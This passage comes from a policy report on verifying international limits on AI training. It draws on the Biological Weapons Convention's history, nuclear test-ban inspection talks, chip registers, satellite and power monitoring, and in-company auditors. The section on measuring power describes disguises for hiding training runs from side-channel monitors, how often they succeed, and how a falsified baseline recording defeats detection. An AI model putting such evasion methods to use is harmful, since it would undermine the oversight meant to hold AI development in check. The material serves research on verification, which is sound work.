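| Pathogens | Growing them | Very little | DNA companies and laboratories, for some organisms |
| AI chips | Advanced factories | Individual chips | ASML, TSMC, memory makers and chip designers |
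| Model weights | Copying a file | Very little | The developer, until the weights leak |

Evidence of smuggling has become much stronger since Horowitz and Kahn wrote in June 2025, which supports their argument. The evidence on China's own production counts against them, because Huawei remains far behind. They are right that chip controls mostly buy time, but so do nuclear controls. Uranium ore is fairly common, and the difficult part is enriching it, which Pakistan and North Korea both learned to do despite efforts to stop them. A supplier that can delay a rival by several years can still help sustain a pause of that length.

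Their objection is much stronger for models that already exist. Chip controls can delay or prevent the training of a new frontier model, and they can limit how many people a company can serve, because running a popular model takes thousands of chips. Chip controls cannot stop a small group from running a copy it already has. A pause on training depends mostly on the kind of control that chips make possible, but it would have to begin before a dangerous model's weights became public.

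Control of the supply chain also gives the most leverage over countries outside the group of suppliers. Nuclear suppliers withhold material from others while several of them keep their own weapons. Hatz notes that proposals to control chips through a club of advanced states draw a complaint also made about the nuclear regime, that they divide the world into countries with the technology and countries without it. This leverage is poorly suited to a pause, because most AI chips are already in the United States, and the leading country would have to restrict its own companies first.

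Withholding new chips would still have a large effect because the world's supply is growing so fast. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is about as large as all the AI computing power that existed at the end of 2025. If ASML and TSMC stopped supplying AI chip production, that growth would soon end, but companies that already had chips would keep them. A government that wanted to stop new training runs on those chips would need to know how their owners were using them.

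## What happened when a dual-use ban had no inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) promised to give up biological weapons but had no way to check on one another, so the convention is the closest precedent for an unverified agreement on AI. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and, while a member, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### Why negotiators left verification out

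Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968 and submitted a draft treaty in 1969. British officials thought reliable inspection was impossible, because a weapons laboratory could look like any other and its staff could destroy the stock within hours. They preferred an imperfect treaty to none. Their draft did assign the UN Secretary-General to investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons.

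The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons until 30 March 1971, when it submitted a draft on biological weapons alone. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* notes that on first reading the draft appeared very similar to the British one. But it left out the British provision for investigations by the UN Secretary-General. Soviet governments had long regarded foreign inspectors as spies, and the United States did not press the point. Under the final text, complaints go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

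The Nixon administration thought it had little to lose from a treaty. It had already renounced its own biological weapons, and Kissinger told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that a treaty would bind other countries to the same position. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would still have nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

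Each government therefore had to check itself. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* described the US plan for the first compliance deadline, in December 1975. Every federal agency would certify its own compliance to President Ford, who would then declare that the United States had complied. But even a government that meant to comply could not be sure what all its agencies were doing. Earlier that year, Senate investigators had learned that CIA employees had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, although Nixon had ordered the destruction of such stocks.

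### The Soviet programme

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s, leading Soviet biologists persuaded the government that genetic engineering could produce better ones. The government approved a large expansion at about the time it signed the treaty, and much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medicines.

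Biopreparat made some medicines, so its cover was partly true. When people learned that a site handled dangerous microbes, officials claimed instead that the work was for defence against foreign weapons. The convention allows defensive research, much of which looks the same as the early stages of weapons work.

By the late 1980s, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at dozens of sites, according to common estimates. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said that one factory in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war came. The Soviet plan relied heavily on such spare capacity, so an inspector might have found large fermenters at many sites but little finished agent.

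American satellites had photographed suspicious buildings by the mid-1970s, but the pictures could not show what went on inside. Secrecy within the programme also helped hide the work, since many employees knew only their own part of it. Alibek later wrote that he had believed the United States was cheating too, until he toured American sites in December 1991. Without verification, members that comply with a ban have no good way to prove it.

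### The Sverdlovsk outbreak and the defectors

In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and some respected American scientists still found the story plausible in 1988.

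President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then led a team that interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been during the day on 2 April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south from the laboratory. Animals died in villages up to 50 km away along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind blew in that direction that day. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever they bought it, not just along that line. The team published its findings in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak.

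By then, Western governments had better evidence of the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the organisation's real purpose. Alibek left in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. The treaty played no part in the discovery. Wasil and colleagues attribute this to its lack of verification and its reliance on states' reports about themselves.

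The treaty did affect what happened next, because Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush could tell Mikhail Gorbachev that his government was breaking the law. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992. It is hard to know how much the law mattered, since the Soviet Union had just collapsed and Russia needed Western money.

### Declarations, VEREX and site visits

Members first tried to repair the treaty by agreeing in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, which they expanded in 1991. The declarations cover high-security laboratories, defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons work. Members are supposed to file them every April, but they face no penalty for missing the deadline, and no international body checks whether the answers are true.

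Fewer than half of the members filed a declaration in a typical year until about 2020, and only slightly more than half have done so since. Many small countries lack the staff to complete a declaration, so a missing one is weak evidence of anything. A completed one is not much better evidence, since the Soviet Union filed declarations from 1987, when its programme was near its peak.

In 1991 members set up a group of government experts called VEREX to study whether verification was technically possible. It examined 21 measures, including satellite photography, surveys of scientific publications, interviews, sampling and permanent monitoring. Its 1993 report found that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could be useful. For example, an inspector might compare a factory's declared output with its purchases, then take samples to see which organisms it grew, though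 the experts did not promise that this would catch a careful cheat.

Governments also learned from real visits. In January 1991 an American and British team toured four Biopreparat sites. The team saw a chamber that seemed suited to testing weapons, and an employee at a Siberian institute let slip that it was working on smallpox, although a Moscow laboratory was then the only Soviet site supposed to hold the virus. Senior officials denied everything. The team left convinced that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program, but it already knew what Pasechnik had said. Inspectors without that knowledge might have accepted the denials.

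The United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a wider exchange of visits in September 1992. Western teams went to more civilian sites in Russia, and Russian teams went to sites in the other two countries, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The Russians pointed to old production equipment and alleged that the Americans were hiding something. The three governments could not agree on terms for the next step, visits to military sites, and the process ended in the mid-1990s. Western inspectors never entered Russia's main military biological laboratories.

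UN inspectors uncovered a hidden biological weapons programme in Iraq, which had signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only after losing the Gulf War in 1991. The inspectors asked foreign suppliers how much growth medium, the food on which laboratories raise bacteria, they had sold to Iraq. About 17 tonnes were missing, far more than Iraq's hospitals could have used, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. Growth medium gave the inspectors something to count, but they also had four years and powers that Iraq would never have granted voluntarily.

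### The draft protocol and its rejection in 2001

A 1994 conference created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding agreement. Its mandate covered "possible verification measures" (reproduced in Dando and Whitby, 2025), wording that allowed governments to join the talks without committing to verification. By 2001 the chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages. Under this draft, members would have had to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would have visited some of them at random. It could also have investigated suspicious sites and outbreaks.

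In July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said that redrafting would not fix it. American officials gave three main reasons. The visits would not catch cheats, because a state could keep its weapons work away from declared sites or clean up before inspectors came. The visits would also put the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence laboratories at risk. Finally, the text might weaken export controls, since some developing countries wanted to use it to challenge refusals to sell them equipment.

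The objections that visits would find too little and reveal too much are compatible, since in Coe and Vaynman's theory both can be true of the same inspections. The first objection was partly right, because a few random visits a year would have been unlikely to find a hidden programme. But the United States compared the protocol with reliable verification, when the real alternative was no visits. Occasional visits might at least have forced a cheat to build separate secret sites instead of hiding a programme inside an apparently normal drug company.

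The American rejection also had political causes. The new Bush administration distrusted treaties that limited American freedom of action, and the American drug industry had lobbied against routine visits. A few weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including one in which a team built a small germ factory from parts on the open market to see whether terrorists could do the same. The government considered the projects legal, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed. Other countries also had doubts about the text, but the American decision meant they did not have to explain them.

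At the end of 2001 the United States also tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year. In 2006 members created a three-person support unit to organise meetings and collect declarations, whereas the chemical weapons inspectorate employs about 500 people.

### The working group of 2022 to 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a conference of treaty members set up a working group "to strengthen the effectiveness and to improve the implementation" of the treaty (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, said it had broken a 21-year deadlock. The group's seven topics include scientific advice and help for members under attack.

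On verification, the draft report would only set up another group to discuss measures to detect and deter violations, "including possible legally binding measures", according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an account of the talks on the disarmament blog The Trench. Even the group's agenda required a compromise. According to a UN transcript, the compromise text in August 2026 listed banned activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment for delivering them, all of which the treaty has covered since 1972.

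According to CBW Events, diplomats had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the report by the end of that month. That percentage is a poor measure of how close they were to success, because the group decides by consensus and every paragraph stays provisional until members adopt the whole report. Some paragraphs that delegates had accepted in private met objections when the chair tried to adopt them in public.

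The main states want different things:

- The United States questioned references to "legally binding" verification in August. It also opposed letting donors such as the European Union pay into a fund for cooperation.
- Russia wants members to declare military laboratories they run abroad, a demand that follows its accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. In December 2025 it blocked the agenda of the annual meeting of members.
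- Iran has raised objections in recent sessions alongside Russia, and the two governments have agreed to cooperate more closely on the treaty.
- India wants any verification to apply equally to every member.
- China wanted the report to endorse biosecurity guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin, but the United States wanted to delete the reference to them.

The hardest dispute, now decades old, is about access to biological equipment and materials and has little to do with inspections. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, some members want easier access for peaceful work, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme. Because the treaty promises both cooperation and disarmament, either side can hold up the whole report.

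The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to agree on a text. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates to reach consensus so that the 2027 review conference could adopt the text. Bencini had warned in August that the whole process might otherwise collapse. The following review conference is due in 2032, and Dando and Whitby think the treaty is unlikely to be strengthened quickly.

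A few delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would be better for strengthening controls on biological weapons. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on their use. The UN Secretary-General can already investigate alleged use under a procedure separate from the BWC. That procedure is also in dispute, and in October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries asked for a review of it, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

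The treaty's complaint procedure has been little help. In 2022 Russia used it to ask the Security Council to investigate laboratories in Ukraine, and no other country has ever used it to request an investigation. China was the only other Council member to vote in favour.

### Proposals to monitor the treaty with AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats who had heard American objections for 24 years. Russia called the idea "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

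The administration gave few details after that. It submitted no paper to the working group and instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva in December 2025. The invitation, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could help with "implementation, verification, and enforcement". Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who gave the main speech, suggested that AI could help governments complete their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect outbreaks early and screen DNA orders. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it to AI, and the speakers avoided a question about how anyone would check that such a system worked.

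The most practical proposal is to check declarations against other information. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes software that would read declarations in many languages alongside scientific papers, company records and other public sources, then point out gaps. If a country declared no high-security laboratory but its scientists published work that required one, an analyst could ask why. This wouldn't require site visits, so companies would have less reason to object.

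Such a tool would produce many false alarms, because secret weapons programmes are rare. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories and five belong to secret programmes. A tool that flagged 80 per cent of those five and 1 per cent of the rest would correctly flag four laboratories and wrongly flag about 100. Telling them apart would probably require visits, which the treaty does not provide for. A careful government would also keep its weapons scientists from publishing, and might plant misleading records.

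Members would have to trust whoever built the system. Russia is unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model trained on American data, and the United States is unlikely to accept one based on a Chinese model. Fluegel writes that nobody in the field expects AI alone to close the treaty's verification gap, but sees Trump's interest as a chance to win American support for other improvements. NTI proposes an international process for assessing how well each country complies, modelled on existing reviews of readiness for health emergencies. Countries might accept this process more readily than inspections, because it would help them fix weaknesses in their own laws and laboratories.

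### Whether the treaty failed, worked or proves little

The case that the treaty failed is straightforward. The Soviet Union, a leading member, expanded its programme after signing, lied about a fatal accident and escaped exposure for years. South Africa also cheated, joining in 1975 and running a smaller programme from 1981. The American government has said in recent reports that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes, although Russia denies this and the public evidence is thin.

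On this reading, an unverified AI agreement would restrain the states that complied and give an advantage to those that cheated. Western governments learned the purpose of the Soviet programme Biopreparat about 16 years after its creation, which roughly fits a 6 per cent chance of exposure each year. At that rate, a secret AI project that needed three years would have about a one in six chance of exposure before it finished. This is one case from a closed society, and employees of American AI companies talk to reporters far more freely than Soviet scientists did. But a Chinese state project might be closer to the Soviet example, and a state that had stopped its own training runs could fall badly behind before it discovered the project.

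Supporters of the treaty argue that more countries would have biological weapons without it. Like CBW Events, Guterres gives the treaty some of the credit, saying it has helped prevent a catastrophe for over 50 years, though he lists its lack of verification among its gaps, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). In the 1990s, American officials suspected about a dozen countries of having programmes, far fewer than had the scientific ability. The treaty also requires members to prevent their own citizens from making the weapons, and many have passed criminal laws to do so.

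If this reading is right, governments should sign an AI agreement even if they can't yet verify it. The agreement would set a clear rule, so employees could report violations, and national laws could make companies obey it. Governments might also strengthen the agreement later, though the BWC, signed in 1972, still has no inspectors.

On a sceptical reading, most members gave up little by joining the treaty. James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, writes in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, and may infect the attacker. He exaggerates when he says that hardly anyone has used them, since Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War and anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001. Still, most governments have done without them, and the United States and Britain had ended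 their programmes before the treaty existed.

The sceptical reading explains most of the record, but not the Soviet Union, which wanted biological weapons enough to employ tens of thousands of people on them. The treaty seems to have held among countries with little interest in these weapons but failed to stop the Soviet programme. It may have dissuaded some countries with moderate interest, but this is hard to show for any particular one.

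The United States and China are keen on AI, so the Soviet Union is a better guide to how they would behave than the average BWC member. Wasil and colleagues similarly conclude that an AI agreement will probably need effective verification because AI may be so valuable strategically. The Soviet violation did limited damage outside the country's own borders because it never used its new weapons in a war. A secret AI project, however, could benefit the country running it without an attack, through better software and faster research, or do harm that nobody intended.

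The value of an unverified promise also depends on what it forbids. CEPA considers general agreements on AI premature, but describes a narrower one in which China, Russia and the United States would promise not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons. It doubts that their leaders are interested at present. They would give up little by making this promise if they already intend to obey the BWC, and it might survive without inspectors for the same reasons the BWC has. A promise to stop training better models would require the United States and China to give up something their companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on, and neither would have much reason to trust the other to comply.

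## Checking compliance with limits on AI

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, examines how far two rivals could verify an agreement on AI. In Daley's hypothetical case, the United States and China agree to declare every very large training run in advance. Both can keep training, but they must let monitors follow the declared runs, and an undeclared run is a violation. The agreement is meant to give each government warning of what its rival is training, so that it has less reason to fear a surprise. A pause would need much the same checks, but cheating would be more tempting because the other side would have paused.

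In Daley's version, companies and cloud providers keep records that they cannot alter without leaving a trace. A technical body that both governments control compares the records with a list of chips and its own measurements, and asks to visit a site when it finds a mismatch. Daley does not set a threshold, so the examples here use 10²⁶ operations, as in the Californian and New York laws. They assume the same chip speed as before (10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent of capacity).

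The monitors would have to find the large sites, account for the chips, and work out what the chips at known sites are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task similarly in *How to Catch a GPU* and conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part to become impossible as the threshold falls.

### Satellite images and electricity records

A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. Removing that much heat takes cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of software that searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones.

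| H100-equivalents at the site | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a shipping container | 79 years | 289 days |

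Satellites therefore suit a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, because a site too small to recognise would need most of a year or longer to reach it. They are little help with the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, because a cluster with no more cooling equipment than a hotel could reach it in a month.

Outsiders already do some of this monitoring without a treaty. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the largest sites through satellite images and building permits, and in November 2026 it added a report on a Huawei data centre at Horinger in China. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had located sites that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for very large sites, so governments could probably find many more.

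Electricity records can help locate data centres because, unlike most commercial buildings, they draw nearly the same power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines have the same steady demand, and American officials have identified 137 in the United States. A government that wanted to hide a data centre could also falsify its own utilities' records. Neither satellite images nor monthly electricity use would show whether a known site was training a new model.

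### Chip registers

A register would record each new AI chip's movement from the factory to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because few companies make advanced chips. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at those companies' factories.

Checking compliance also means confirming that chips stay at their registered locations. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing American export controls. One method times a chip's reply to a message. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,500 km from the sender.

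The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require checks on chips' locations through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. China would be very unlikely to accept trackers that only American officials could read, so a treaty would need a tracking system that both countries ran.

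### Measuring power at a known site

When a large model is being trained, the chips calculate together, then use less power while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Running a finished model (inference) has no such regular cycle, so it may be possible to tell the two apart with a power meter.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's main power supply. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Of the eight disguises they then tried, the most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of those runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this disguise took about two to four times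 as much compute.

These results are encouraging, but nobody has repeated them at a real data centre. Machinery with a similar rhythm would also cause false alarms. A frontier training run lasts for weeks, which should give monitors many more chances to notice it, unless whatever hides it on the first day also hides it on later days.

Tests on real hardware have so far covered one chip at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy. It detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of four disguises. Under the fourth, which mixed brief, light training with ordinary use, it detected 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model.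 An extra test designed for this disguise raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69 per cent.

Inspectors may not know in advance how a developer will disguise hidden training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore used only recordings of permitted work on one chip as a baseline and had software flag anything different. The software caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

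At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Monitors could ignore most of them by responding only when many chips raise alarms at once, as would happen in a large training run. A more serious weakness is that the method needs an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator includes some training in that recording, the software can later miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

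### Logs, repeated calculations and chips that vouch for themselves

A developer saves copies of the weights during a training run, together with a record of the data used between one copy and the next. Inspectors can choose some stretches of the run at random, repeat them on computers that both governments trust, and compare the resulting weights. If the records for 5 per cent of the stretches were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But nobody has yet built computers that both governments would trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists as unsolved the problem of detecting data and code designed to deceive someone who repeats only part of a run.

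The logs also have to account for all of a site's computing time. A site with a million chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations a year. If the logs missed 3 per cent of that, the missing operations would total almost four times the threshold. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

Inspectors cannot tell from energy use alone how much hidden computing an operator is doing, because the same amount of electricity can power different amounts of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that inspectors can reduce this uncertainty by repeating the declared work on their own hardware and measuring the energy it takes. They still would not know how efficiently an operator could run any hidden work.

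Chips could also provide evidence of what software they are running. Some contain a secret key that they can use to sign a statement about the software, and an outsider can check the signature without seeing the software itself. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's version is suited to checking a single chip but is not yet ready to cover a whole frontier training run. Each government would also have to trust chips designed by the other country's companies, and perhaps replace older chips that lack these features.

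Recording the traffic between chips would reduce this dependence on the chip designer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to do this, which so far is only a schematic design. A cruder option is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that they can run existing models but not train large new ones together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this promising and hard to fake, but warns that it depends on current training methods.

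Whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying are available now. They can uncover any kind of violation, including one at an undeclared site. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

### Three inspections or seven

Even good instruments leave some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they will accept. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued over this between 1958 and 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

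The negotiators argued for years about the number of visits. The United States originally asked for 20 a year. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that it had been insisting on 12 to 20 and had come down to eight to ten. By February 1963 it was asking for seven. The Soviet Union offered three and withdrew the offer in 1961. At the end of 1962 it again suggested two or three, partly because its officials believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

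The original figure of 20 inspections a year had some scientific basis. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that the Americans wanted to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. Suppose ten of the 100 were secret tests and inspectors chose where to go at random. Seven visits would give them about an even chance of finding at least one test, and three visits about one chance in four. Inspectors could improve the odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But seismologists could not determine whether one chance in four was enough to deter cheating, because that depended on what the Soviet Union would gain from a test and lose from exposure.

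The later numbers were bargaining positions. An American delegate told the Geneva conference that his government had proposed seven "as a forward move", according to a United Nations transcript. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy would have considered six or even five. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing, and conservative senators had long demanded an ironclad system. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the United States would be in more danger without a treaty than with an imperfect one. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

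A compromise on five inspections might not have been enough, since the two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The treaty they signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect without inspectors. Underground testing continued and became routine.

Governments that agreed to declare training runs would have to settle similar questions about how large a hidden run monitors must be able to catch, how reliably, and how soon. Daley expects some critics to find real faults and others to present every imaginable way to cheat as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

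### How the problems feed one another

Daley mainly argues that attempts to solve one verification problem can make another worse. Monitors who check a training run may also learn commercial and military secrets. A government that fears this will release less information, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's domestic opponents then use the uncertainty to demand more proof, which requires more access.

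Better monitoring software does not necessarily make compliance easier to check, because governments may share less data as the software improves. Software that can detect a hidden training run in routine records can also use them to work out when a laboratory runs its experiments or how often its chips fail. Records that reveal little today may reveal much more to a better AI system in five years, so a government has to consider the worst that anyone might learn from the data it shares.

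A power-measuring probe that can distinguish training from inference could be developed into a spying device. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, researchers have used physical signals from computers to recover the design and weights of AI models, and have used a related method to reconstruct users' text.

Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that yields evidence of compliance and very little else, and that lets the inspected country check what information leaves the site. One precedent is the sensor for the 1987 missile treaty, which, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains, distinguished banned missiles from permitted ones by measuring neutrons. A slow power meter might play a similar role for AI. The simulated meter needed only two readings a second for the whole data centre, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million a second from one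 chip. The slow meter should therefore reveal much less about the model, although it would still show when the site was training.

Daley also wants American and Chinese experts to start testing such methods together before their governments take up negotiating positions. Scientists worked together this way on monitoring nuclear tests and developed many of the ideas behind the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system, but it took them two decades. Experts on AI would have to work in much shorter cycles.

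The feedback is a real danger, but it is strongest for methods that need access to a site. A better satellite can reassure one government without requiring anything new from the other. The feedback should also be weaker if the two sides agree on a standard of proof at the start, although the test-ban talks show how hard such agreement is to reach.

### Auditors inside the companies

Choussat and Khoja think compliance can be checked without perfect instruments. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), they propose putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each country's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read, but not change, internal messages, code and computing logs. Most of these records already exist because companies monitor their own employees and experiments. AI systems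 could search the records for signs of a violation.

Inspectors inside an AI company could check more than whether it had declared its large training runs. They could also see whether it was using AI agents to design better AI, or improving a finished model with further training. A power meter can show that chips are busy, but not what they are computing. A company with thousands of employees would find it extremely difficult to organise a large secret run with such inspectors present.

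One objection to such checks is that each country would be giving its companies' secrets to its main rival. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets leak anyway, through staff who change jobs, hackers and spies. They also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

The reply is only partly convincing. A spy may get some of a company's secrets, at some risk, but inspectors would have constant legal access to nearly all of them. The leading country would lose more than its rival, and Daley notes that a leading country that expects a lasting advantage has little reason to join even a modest agreement. The warhead counts are also a weak precedent, because inspectors could count warheads without seeing their designs. An AI company that works for the armed forces also has military secrets in the systems that inspectors would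 examine.

Their proposal is still the best available answer to the claim that verification must wait for years of research. If both governments became frightened enough of AI, they might accept the loss of secrets, as they would many other losses in an emergency. Inspectors could start work in the main companies while engineers developed less intrusive methods. If an agreement covered only large runs, governments could give inspectors much narrower access.

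### A secret state programme

A government that meant to cheat would probably keep its AI programme away from companies with foreign inspectors. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for such a programme by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, then checking satellite images and electricity use. They believe this would make a large project hard to hide.

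The records have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to identify most of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the top of that range could pass the 10²⁶ threshold in a month.

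A government could set AI chips aside before inspections began. The Chinese government could also draw on Huawei's production, so inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories as well as the records of Nvidia and TSMC. Chinese officials would similarly worry that American intelligence agencies could run a model in a classified data centre. An agreement that exempted such sites would leave an obvious place to cheat, but few governments would open them to a rival.

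A secret AI programme would also need skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, so intelligence agencies could notice if many of them stopped publishing or changed employers. Such changes would be useful evidence, but the Soviet biological programme employed far more people and kept its purpose secret for about 16 years. A secret AI programme would also need fewer people if AI agents did more of the research.

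The auditors would therefore be good at catching a company that cheated but poor at catching a state. Finding a secret programme would depend mainly on chip records and intelligence work, which have a reasonable chance of exposing a site with more than 100,000 chips but much less chance of exposing one with about 10,000. That may be tolerable for an agreement on warning, because a hidden site would fall further behind the declared ones each year if the register kept new chips out of it. During a pause, however, the declared sites would stop training better models, so the hidden chips would be much more valuable.

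### Which parts resemble nuclear or biological inspection

A rival can look for large training sites from space, much as it can for nuclear reactors. Inspectors can also count the chips inside and compare the total with the supplier's records, as they do with fuel assemblies. Training and inference even seem to leave different physical traces, though there is no evidence yet from full-sized data centres.

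Checking limits on AI stops resembling nuclear inspection when inspectors have to judge what a permitted activity is for. Two data centres could run the same existing model on the same number of chips, one to answer customers' questions and the other to have thousands of copies search for better ways to train AI. Both would be running inference and neither would have exceeded a training limit, so counting chips would not distinguish them, and measuring power use might not either.

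An inspector has the same difficulty with a vaccine maker's fermenter, and has to ask who ordered the work and where the product is going. At an AI company, the answers would be in research plans, code and conversations with staff. Auditors like those Choussat and Khoja propose could find these answers, but this is the information that companies and governments most want to protect.

An agreement to declare large training runs could be checked mostly with the kind of evidence used to verify nuclear agreements. A pause that also covered research by AI agents, or further training of existing models, would require much more of the kind of evidence needed to verify limits on biological weapons.

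## Military usefulness and stigma: why states gave up biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, though no treaty required it and the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. He could act alone because his officials had concluded that the weapons were of little use to the United States.

### What American officials believed in 1969

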